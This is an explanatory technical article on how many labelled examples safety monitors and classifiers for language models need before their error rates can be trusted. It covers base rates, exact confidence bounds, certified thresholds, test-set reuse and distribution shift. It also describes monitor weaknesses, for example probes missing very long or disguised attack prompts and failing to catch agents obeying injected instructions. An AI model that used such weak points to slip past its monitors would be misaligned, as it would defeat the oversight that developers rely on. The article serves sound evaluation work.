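# How much data safety monitors and classifiers need before their error after distribution shift can be trusted

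## What does it mean to trust a monitor's error rate?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers of large language models use monitors to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to detect software agents that an attacker has redirected. Every monitor misses some dangerous cases and flags some harmless ones. Developers measure both error rates on labelled examples, then rely on those rates for unlabelled traffic that may not resemble the examples. The number of labels needed to justify this depends on which error rate the developer means and whose traffic it applies to.

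### Monitors, scores and thresholds

The cheapest monitors are probes. While a language model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies such a vector x by a vector of weights w, adds an offset b and squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·x + b)

Training fits w and b and leaves the language model frozen. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models used as monitors. Linear probes began as a tool for analysing networks (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, 2026) and now run in live products.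 Google uses probes to detect cyberattack requests to its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them.

Guard models, which are separate language models that a developer fine-tunes (trains further) to tell harmful text from harmless, are among the monitors that use the most compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead of one such filter at about 25%. They also test an intermediate option, retraining only the last layers of the main model. Developers can also combine a linear probe with a guard model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a linear probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned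 guard model.

The running example is a chat service with a linear probe on its language model. The probe gives each request one score, and a score above a fixed threshold raises an alarm. A request counts as dangerous if it breaks the service's written policy, for instance by asking for working help with a cyberattack. The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that raise one. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. The base rate is the share of dangerous requests in the traffic, which depends on the users, not the probe.

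### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of "high-stakes" conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Such conversations are not quite the same as dangerous requests, but the table uses the two rates as an example and applies them to 100,000 requests. The dangerous and harmless requests are first equal in number, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, and then follow an invented but more realistic base rate of 0.1% dangerous requests. The last column is for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

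| | Probe, 50% dangerous | Probe, 0.1% dangerous | No alarms ever, 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 21,500 | 43 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 28,500 | 57 | 100 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 | 0 |
| Harmless requests passed | 49,500 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 97.7% | 4.1% | – |

The probe misses 57% of dangerous requests in both of its columns, yet its accuracy rises from 71.0% to 98.9% when danger becomes rare. The useless monitor's accuracy is even higher. At a low base rate, misses barely affect accuracy, so it is close to one minus the false-alarm rate.

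The last row is the monitor's precision. With base rate π, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applied this formula to detectors of agents that hidden instructions had turned against their users. One detector caught 77.1% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. In the eleven published evaluations it audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Guard models have the same problem. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a precision of 11.4% for one general-purpose guard model on real user traffic with a few percent of harmful input. It warns that rankings on test sets enriched with harmful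 input do not carry over to such traffic. Since operators seldom know their base rate well, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

Even the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless sessions the monitor is run on. The same detector from Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look like attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives.

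Composite scores can also hide a high miss rate. Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by a weighted average of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for choosing which classifier to deploy, since attacks are rare and users dislike refusals. But the classifier with the lowest composite error, 2.04%, missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and 20.65% of those that an automated red-teaming procedure had disguised.

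### AUROC and the error at a threshold

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on the base rate of dangerous cases.

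Most of a monitor's AUROC, the area under its ROC curve, can come from false-alarm rates too high to use. A chat service might tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of requests, and the part of the curve below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Suppose one probe scores 98% of dangerous requests above every harmless one and scatters the other 2% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. A second probe scores 1% of harmless requests, such as questions from computer security students, above every dangerous request, and the other 99% below every dangerous request. Its AUROC is also 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the first probe catches about 98% of dangerous requests and the second catches none.

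Real probes fall between these extremes. The probe with the 43% detection rate had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development sets that McKenzie and colleagues used to choose it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and use a variant that spaces false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% logarithmically. They prefer this to the detection rate at one false-alarm rate, which they find too noisy. That is sensible for comparing designs, but a service runs at one threshold, so its operators cannot average the noise away and have to estimate its size.

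*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) defines probe error as 1 − AUROC. An error of 0.056 for its probe that separates false factual statements from true ones means that the probe ranks a random false statement and a random true one in the wrong order 5.6% of the time. This figure does not determine the probe's miss rate at any threshold.

### One monitor's error, its estimate and the average over training sets

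Once the probe's weights and threshold are fixed, its true miss rate on a given population is a single number, the probability that a random dangerous request from that population raises no alarm. The service cannot observe this number directly, but it can label a sample of n dangerous requests, count the k misses, and estimate the rate as k/n. Another sample of the same size would probably give a slightly different estimate, even though the probe has not changed.

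A third quantity, easily confused with the true error, is the average true error over all training sets of the same size. Had the service trained on a different sample of examples, it would have obtained different weights and so a different true error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write Err_XY for the error of the model fitted to the training data (X, Y), and Err for the average. Someone comparing training methods may want Err, but someone about to deploy a particular model wants Err_XY.

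The average error of a training procedure can differ noticeably from the error of one model it produces. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, found that individual runs could vary substantially, and selected the run with the lowest error on a separate validation set. This variation comes from the random start and not from the sample of examples, but the problem is the same: the average may not match the error of the one run that is deployed. Cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, also gives information about the average. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) describes it as an evaluation of a training procedure rather than of the particular model it produced.

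### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source is the distribution from which the service drew its training and test examples, and the target is the one that the probe meets in use. Any difference between them is distribution shift. With x for the request and y for its label, dangerous or harmless, one can factor the joint distribution in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

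Each of the usual kinds of shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed. The vocabulary goes back at least to Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), and many authors follow the taxonomy in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, the chat service might raise its length limit, and users might start pasting in whole code repositories. The correct label for any given request under the policy stays the same, but the probe now receives requests unlike those it was trained on. Its miss rate can change greatly as a result. In Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of very long ones at the same threshold.

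Label shift is a change in p(y) with p(x | y) fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates it with an example from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. In the chat service, a news story might triple the number of people who ask for a certain kind of attack, in the same words as before. The miss rate depends only on the scores of dangerous requests and the false-alarm rate only on the scores of harmless ones, so neither changes, but precision and accuracy do because they also depend on how common dangerous requests are.

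Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) itself. Suppose the service amends its policy so that exploit code for old, patched software flaws now counts as dangerous. The traffic and the probe are the same the next day, but the miss rate may have jumped, and some stored labels are now wrong.

Covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time if the policy settles the label of every request without ambiguity, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. Which shift holds also depends on the choice of x. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that label shift still holds when the inputs are replaced by a less informative summary, such as a probe's score, but covariate shift generally does not. For example, most short requests that score 0.8 might be dangerous, while most long requests with that score are harmless. As long requests become more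 common, the chance of danger at a score of 0.8 falls, even though the label of each full request is unchanged. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot settle which of the two shifts has occurred, so someone has to argue for one of them from knowledge of the service.

### Four uses of labelled data

The service needs labels to train the probe, set its threshold, test it before deployment and audit it afterwards. The number of labels needed is different for each.

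Training uses labeled examples to set a monitor's weights. These examples don't need to have the same proportions as real traffic, and they are often synthetic. For example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The number of examples a probe needs depends on how cleanly the activations it reads separate dangerous examples from harmless ones and on how varied the dangers are.

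The labeled examples used to set the threshold form the calibration set. A service needs mainly harmless requests, which are plentiful, to set a threshold for a particular false-alarm rate, but it needs dangerous ones to target a miss rate. Training examples are a poor substitute because the probe has already been fitted to them. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 80% of the attacks in their training data, but one of their detectors, a recurrent neural network, caught 68.2% of the attacks in new sessions from the same benchmark.

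Test labels reliably measure the finished monitor's error only if they weren't used to build or tune it. For one analysis in Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for averaging two classifiers to minimise successful attacks on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their main combination, so the distortion there is probably slight, but the resulting figure is no longer a clean test. The precision of a miss-rate estimate depends on the number of dangerous examples in the test set, and adding harmless ones doesn't improve it.

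Audit labels come from the target after deployment. A service would want them because a monitor can behave differently there than on the data used to set its threshold. In Constitutional Classifiers++, two of the systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Counting refusals is enough to detect such a gap. It also puts an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, since false alarms cannot outnumber alarms. Misses are much harder to count. In the table's example of rare danger, 57 of the 98,958 requests that raised no alarm are misses, about one in 1,700, so a reviewer who labels unflagged requests at random will usually read many harmless ones before finding a miss.

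### A bound on a named error

A trusted error rate is a confidence bound on a specific error, for a specific population, under stated assumptions. A 95% upper bound on the miss rate m is a number U, computed from the sample by a method that gives m ≤ U for at least 95% of the samples that could have been drawn. The 95% describes the method, since any particular bound is either right or wrong. For example, if the sample was random and the labels are correct, the chat service might claim with 95% confidence that its probe, at its current threshold, misses at most a fifth of the dangerous English-language requests that arrived in June.

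Many published error rates lack one of these parts, often the population. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and discarded conversations that were rated 4 to 7 or whose rating was uncertain. Their error rates therefore apply only to clear cases. A service that receives many borderline requests should expect different error rates, even if the test set was large.

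The assumptions matter most once the data have changed. If July differs from June only by label shift, the bound on the miss rate still holds. Under covariate shift, the bound needs a correction, which must be estimated from data and so adds uncertainty. If the policy changes, the June labels can't be used to bound the new miss rate until someone has checked them against the new rules.

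## How many test examples does an error rate need when nothing has shifted?

Suppose that the traffic after deployment has the same distribution as the test data. The chat service draws n dangerous requests independently from that distribution, labels them correctly and counts k misses. If the probe's true miss rate is p, each request is a miss with probability p whatever happened to the others, so k follows the binomial distribution:

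P(k misses) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. The same formula covers false alarms, with harmless requests in place of dangerous ones. Langford (2005) notes in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that the argument's only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the right distribution.

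### Estimating an error to within one point

The observed rate k/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n it is roughly normal, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p in 95% of samples. Setting that distance equal to a margin ε and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / ε²

Measuring an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 test examples, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The number also depends on the error rate itself, which the service doesn't know yet. If a probe misses 57% of dangerous requests, like the one in the earlier table, measuring its miss rate to within one percentage point takes 9,416 dangerous requests.

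Hoeffding's inequality avoids both the normal approximation and the dependence on p. For every p and every n,

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the chance of being wrong, gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). At 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this is 18,445 labels whatever the error rate, ten times the binomial figure for a 5% error rate. The number is larger partly because it has to cover an error rate of 50%, where k/n varies most, and partly because the inequality is loose.

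The normal approximation is simpler, but it is unreliable at the low error rates that a good monitor should have. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one error, and the upper limit for those samples drops from just above 0.5% to just below it when n goes from 591 to 592. A sample with no errors is worse, because the interval has zero width and the service would be claiming that the probe is perfect.

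### Exact bounds and the zero-failure rule

The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. After k misses in n cases, the upper bound U is the error rate at which a count of k or fewer would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k

If the true rate were above U, a count this low would occur in less than a fraction δ of samples. Langford compares the two-sided version of this bound with Hoeffding's inequality for a classifier that made 38 errors in 100 cases. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 26% to 50%, while the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The exact calculation's advantage grows as the error rate approaches zero.

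Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because a nominal 95% interval often contains the true rate in well over 95% of samples. They recommend other intervals for general use, except when the stated confidence must be a strict minimum, and they add that better exact methods exist even then. A safety claim seems to need that minimum, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is a sensible default.

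When the test finds no misses at all, the equation reduces to (1 − U)^n = δ. To certify a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the service needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which means 299 dangerous cases without a miss. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound after n clean cases is roughly 3/n. Each miss makes the test longer:

| Bound to certify, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
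|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The service has to pick a column before it starts labeling. If it labels 59 cases, finds a miss and continues to 93, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the actual confidence level is below 95%.

These sample sizes are minimums, and a good probe can easily fail a test that small. A probe with a true miss rate of 0.5% catches all 299 dangerous cases only 22% of the time. A developer who expects to certify a miss rate below 1% with such a probe should plan for a much larger sample and a test that allows several misses.

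### Finding the dangerous cases

For a miss rate, n counts only dangerous cases. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample needs about 590,000 requests, on average, to include the 59 dangerous ones needed for a 5% bound. To be 95% sure of getting 59, the service would have to label about 720,000. A 1% bound takes about three million labels. A false-alarm rate needs far fewer labels because nearly every random request is harmless. About 300 are enough to establish a 1% bound if none of them raised an alarm.

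The service could write its own dangerous requests or pay a red team to write them. This makes n easy to reach, but the bound then applies only to requests like the ones they write. The service can also use the probe's scores to choose which requests to label. This finds rare cases faster than random sampling, but it requires a different estimator, which is covered later.

### Certifying a threshold

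So far the threshold was fixed before the test, but the service also has to choose it. The obvious method is to set it so that 5% of the harmless calibration requests score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each, with the two classes equally likely. The true false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in about half of them, as expected, since a threshold that fits the sample exactly is about as likely to be too low as too high. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

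Their remedy is to put the threshold at one of the calibration scores and calculate the risk exactly. Sort the m harmless scores and take the r-th highest as the threshold. Let q be the score that a share α of all harmless requests exceed. The threshold breaks the budget α only if it lies below q, and this happens only if fewer than r of the m calibration scores exceed q. Each of them does so with probability α, so

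P(false-alarm rate > α) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j = 0, …, r − 1

The service picks the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. This works for any distribution of scores. If the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, ties only make the method more conservative.

With r = 1 the threshold is the highest harmless score and the sum is (1 − α)^m. No other choice of r is safer, so a certified threshold exists only if

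m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm budget and 299 for 1%, the same numbers as in the zero-failure rule. A budget of 0.1%, the level at which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two of their thresholds, takes 2,995. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example with 150 normal items. These are enough for budgets of 10%, 5% and 2%, but even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 77.85% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within 1%. With fewer cases than the minimum, the method in *E-valuator* (2025), which calibrates verifiers of AI agents, sets the threshold to infinity, so the false-alarm guarantee holds but the monitor never raises an alarm.

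A monitor calibrated on the minimum number of harmless cases also misses more dangerous requests than one calibrated on a larger set. When the threshold is the highest of 59 harmless scores, the true false-alarm rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, against a budget of 5%. With 1,000 harmless cases, the certified threshold is the 39th highest score and the average rate is 3.9%. This threshold is lower, so the monitor catches more dangerous requests under the same guarantee.

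The minimum applies separately to each group that needs a guarantee, such as each language. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which studies a monitor for surgery, reports that 90% confidence requires at least 22 cases per group for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. If any group has fewer cases than its minimum, the paper's certified rule never confirms anything for any group.

The calculation also works for a miss rate, with dangerous scores in place of harmless ones, but dangerous cases are scarce. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 6,365 historical observations, only 60 of which preceded a state-led mass killing, and they wanted to limit the share of those killings that the classifier missed. Their procedure uses half of the rare cases for training and half to set the threshold. Thirty cases are too few to certify a miss rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence.

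### Many chances to raise an alarm

A false-alarm budget only makes sense for a particular unit. If a reviewer reads a whole agent session whenever any step in it raises an alarm, the rate that matters is the share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk in this way for the steps of a single output. Suppose each of n steps in a harmless session raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others. The session raises one with probability

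1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% error rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten steps would require an error rate of about 0.5% per step.

Steps in one session are rarely independent, because they share a user, a task and most of their text. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the session rate would be 5% if all ten always raised alarms together and 50% if no two ever did. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a rate of p per step therefore only shows that the rate for a session of n steps is between p and np (or 1, if np is larger), and that testing more steps doesn't narrow this range.

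The fix is to calibrate on the highest score from each harmless session, as *E-valuator* does. The service then needs 59 independent harmless sessions for a 5% budget, however long they are. *When accuracy hides risk* proves that a guarantee on the maximum covers a monitor that checks every second of a window, with no correction for repeated checks. The guarantee doesn't cover windows longer than those in the calibration data, so a service that calibrates on ten-step sessions has no guarantee for twenty-step ones.

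Correlation also reduces the value of extra rows when the service only wants the rate per step. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two rows of the same session, then n rows in sessions of k rows each are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent rows. With ρ = 0.5, 590 rows from 59 ten-step sessions give the precision of about 107. A developer who enters 590 into the binomial formula would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

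### Reusing the test set

These sample sizes assume that nobody used the test labels to choose the probe. Suppose the service tries twenty probes on the same 100 dangerous requests and keeps the one with the fewest misses. If every probe has a true miss rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the chosen probe will typically miss about five requests, and the service will report a miss rate of about 5%, half the true rate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that the test error of a model chosen this way can substantially understate its true error.

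If the service fixes its list of candidates before the test, correcting for the number of candidates takes relatively few extra labels. The chance that at least one of K estimates is wrong is at most K times the chance for one, so replacing δ with δ/K is enough. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) uses this Bonferroni correction when the same sample is used to choose among many alarm settings and to certify the chosen one. For 100 probes, the Hoeffding sample for a one-point margin rises from 18,445 to 41,471 labels, and the clean test for a 1% bound rises from 299 to 757 cases.

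Developers rarely work from a fixed list, though. They look at a test result, change the probe and test again, so each new probe depends on the test labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) compare the two situations in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The largest estimation error among K classifiers grows like √(log K / n) if they are fixed in advance, but in the worst case it grows like √(K/n) if they are chosen one after another in response to the results.

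A simple attack can do this damage by submitting classifiers that guess at random, noting which ones score well, and combining them in a vote weighted by their scores. The vote agrees with the test labels more often than chance would, even though none of the classifiers has learned anything about the task. A fresh test set in every round would guard against the worst case, but by the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), 100 rounds at a one-point margin take about 4.1 million labels. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) argues that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not solve the problem, since the developer would still be using the same data to make choices and to validate the final classifier. It instead proposes putting a mechanism between the developer and the test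 set that adds noise to the answers the developer receives.

Reuse has done much less damage to large image benchmarks than the worst case would suggest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews studies that built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of reuse. Accuracy fell on the new images, but newer models kept their lead over older ones, and the studies found little or no sign that developers had overfitted to the old test sets. One explanation is that the models make similar mistakes, which gives developers fewer lucky results to choose from. Feldman and colleagues' strongest attack gained only about three percentage points on ImageNet after 5,000 queries.

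This gives little reassurance about safety monitors. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, and Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. A monitor has two classes and may have only a few dozen dangerous test cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each as a validation set after it has been used for testing. If dangerous cases are too scarce for that, the service can at least reserve one test set and use it only once, after fixing the probe and the threshold.

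### Gao's audit of four monitoring settings

Gao applied the certified-threshold method to activation probes in four settings. In each, Gao compared a monitor that reads only visible information, such as the text, with one that reads activations and one that uses both. Gao set the thresholds using independent harmless calibration cases, at 95% confidence, for budgets of 5% and 10%. Gao chose a target for the project of catching at least 80% of the positive cases at both budgets, and no monitor met it.

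Two settings used existing data. MUP is the high-stakes benchmark from McKenzie and colleagues. In LASR, the monitor predicts, before a small Llama model writes anything, whether it will refuse a request. The other two settings were new tests with rules that Gao fixed in advance. In AgentDojo, an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor reads the model's activations before each action in a web browser and predicts whether the task will fail.

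| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | False alarms at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | False alarms at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
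| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 23 | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

On MUP and LASR, the joint monitor stayed within both false-alarm budgets, and the activations helped. The text-based monitor exceeded the 10% budget on LASR, with 11.8% false alarms. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more of the positive cases than the text-based monitor on MUP, and 11 points more on LASR. The false-alarm rate on MUP was only 0.7% because the calibration set was small. With 69 harmless cases, the only certified threshold for a 5% budget was the highest score, which was far stricter than the budget required. For LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also occurred in the training data. On the 762 that did not, the joint monitor's detection rates were about one percentage point lower.

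On AgentDojo, a secondary monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. The contrast is real, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the AUROC ranks single attempts while the threshold applies to whole cases. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold was calibrated on the highest score among a case's safe attempts. The main activation monitor, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 over whole cases and caught two of the 38.

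The 10% thresholds on AgentDojo failed in a different way. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%, and the joint and text-based monitors each did so on 15, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the distributions differed, although both came from one benchmark with the same agent and the same attack. The split kept user tasks in the calibration set out of the test set, which may have been enough to cause the difference. More calibration data from the same tasks would not have corrected the thresholds.

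On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, and the test produced 2,237 rows, one per browser action. But calibration had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set an alarm threshold for a false-alarm budget of 10%, which needs 29 cases, or 5%, which needs 59. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao does not count its zero false alarms as a success. By the same formula, 23 cases could have supported a budget of about 12%.

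Gao had required at least 40 positive test cases on AgentDojo but got 38, and so labels that test "support-insufficient". The shortfall matters little for the most striking result, zero detections in 38 cases, which puts the detection rate below 8% at 95% confidence if the cases are independent. It matters more when comparing a monitor that caught one case with a monitor that caught two. The number of attempts per case matters too. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor caught 5% of positive cases with ten attempts per case and 36% in a later check with one attempt, but only 14 positive cases were left in that check.

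Both new tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. Gao had seen earlier results on MUP and LASR before running the analysis. The four settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so we can't infer from the audit how often activation monitors fail in deployment, and Gao doesn't claim otherwise.

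## How do training size and shift change the error of a linear discriminant?

The binomial formulas apply to a probe that has already been trained. They can't predict how much it would improve with twice the training data, or how a given change in the traffic would affect its error rates. Those predictions need a model of the data. The best understood model has two Gaussian classes, and statisticians have derived the exact error of a linear classifier on it for the case of many training examples and many features. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a later section discusses whether the results carry over to them.

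### Two Gaussian classes

Let x be the vector of p activations that the chat service's probe reads. Suppose that harmless requests follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀ and dangerous requests one with mean μ₁. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If the two classes are equally common, no classifier makes fewer errors than the one that raises an alarm when

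(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2) > 0

A linear discriminant is a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and a threshold halfway between the class means μ₀ and μ₁. Its score wᵀx is the weighted sum written earlier as w·x. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which requests vary a lot for reasons unrelated to danger.

The separation Δ measures how far apart the classes are:

Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

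The scores of each class form a bell curve, and the centres of the two curves are Δ standard deviations apart. The threshold is Δ/2 standard deviations from each centre, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With Δ = 3, the value used in the rest of this section, both rates are 6.7%. Only features that separate the classes better can lower both rates, however much data is available.

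The service doesn't know μ₀, μ₁ or Σ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) replaces each mean with the average of that class's training examples, and Σ with the pooled sample covariance Σ̂, computed from the deviations of all n training examples from their own class averages. We want to know how much error these replacements add.

### Why a large training set can still be too small

Textbook theory keeps the number of features p fixed and lets the number of training examples n grow. The estimates then converge to the true values, and the error of LDA converges to the best possible error, Φ(−Δ/2). This result doesn't show how large n has to be. *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (Bodnar, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) calculated the error for 50 to 250 training examples per class. With 10 features, it was close to the best possible error. With 50 or 75 features, the gap could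 be very large.

LDA has to estimate a covariance matrix, which contains 55 distinct numbers for 10 features and about eight million for 4,000 features. With 4,000 features, a training set of 8,000 requests has only two examples per feature.

Statisticians therefore use a different limit, in which n and p both grow and their ratio p/n tends to a constant γ, the dimension ratio. The separation Δ stays fixed, since the problem would otherwise become trivial or hopeless. In this limit the estimates never become accurate enough for LDA to reach the best possible error. If the training set has equally many examples of each class, and the classes are equally common in the target, the error tends to

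Φ( −Δ²√(1 − γ) / (2√(Δ² + 4γ)) ) for γ < 1

Φ( −Δ²√(γ − 1) / (2γ√(Δ² + 4γ)) ) for γ > 1

*High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives both formulas. The formula for γ < 1 holds for any invertible Σ. When γ > 1, there are more features than examples and Σ̂ has no inverse, so the rule uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ̂ in the directions where the training examples vary and ignores the others. Cheng and colleagues state the formula for γ > 1 for any Σ as well, but a step in their proof is valid only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

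A limit is useful to the service only if it is accurate at realistic sizes. Dobriban and Wager (2018), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, compared similar formulas with simulations at n = p = 500 and found close agreement. The error also converges for a single training set, not just on average, so the formulas describe the service's own probe. Under this model, when n and p are both large, two training sets of the same size give probes with nearly the same error.

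### The cost of noisy means and a noisy covariance

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, separate the two sources of estimation error. They first assume that Σ is known and only the means need estimating, then the reverse. For γ < 1 and equal class sizes, the two costs simply multiply:

error = Φ( −(Δ/2) · Δ/√(Δ² + 4γ) · √(1 − γ) )

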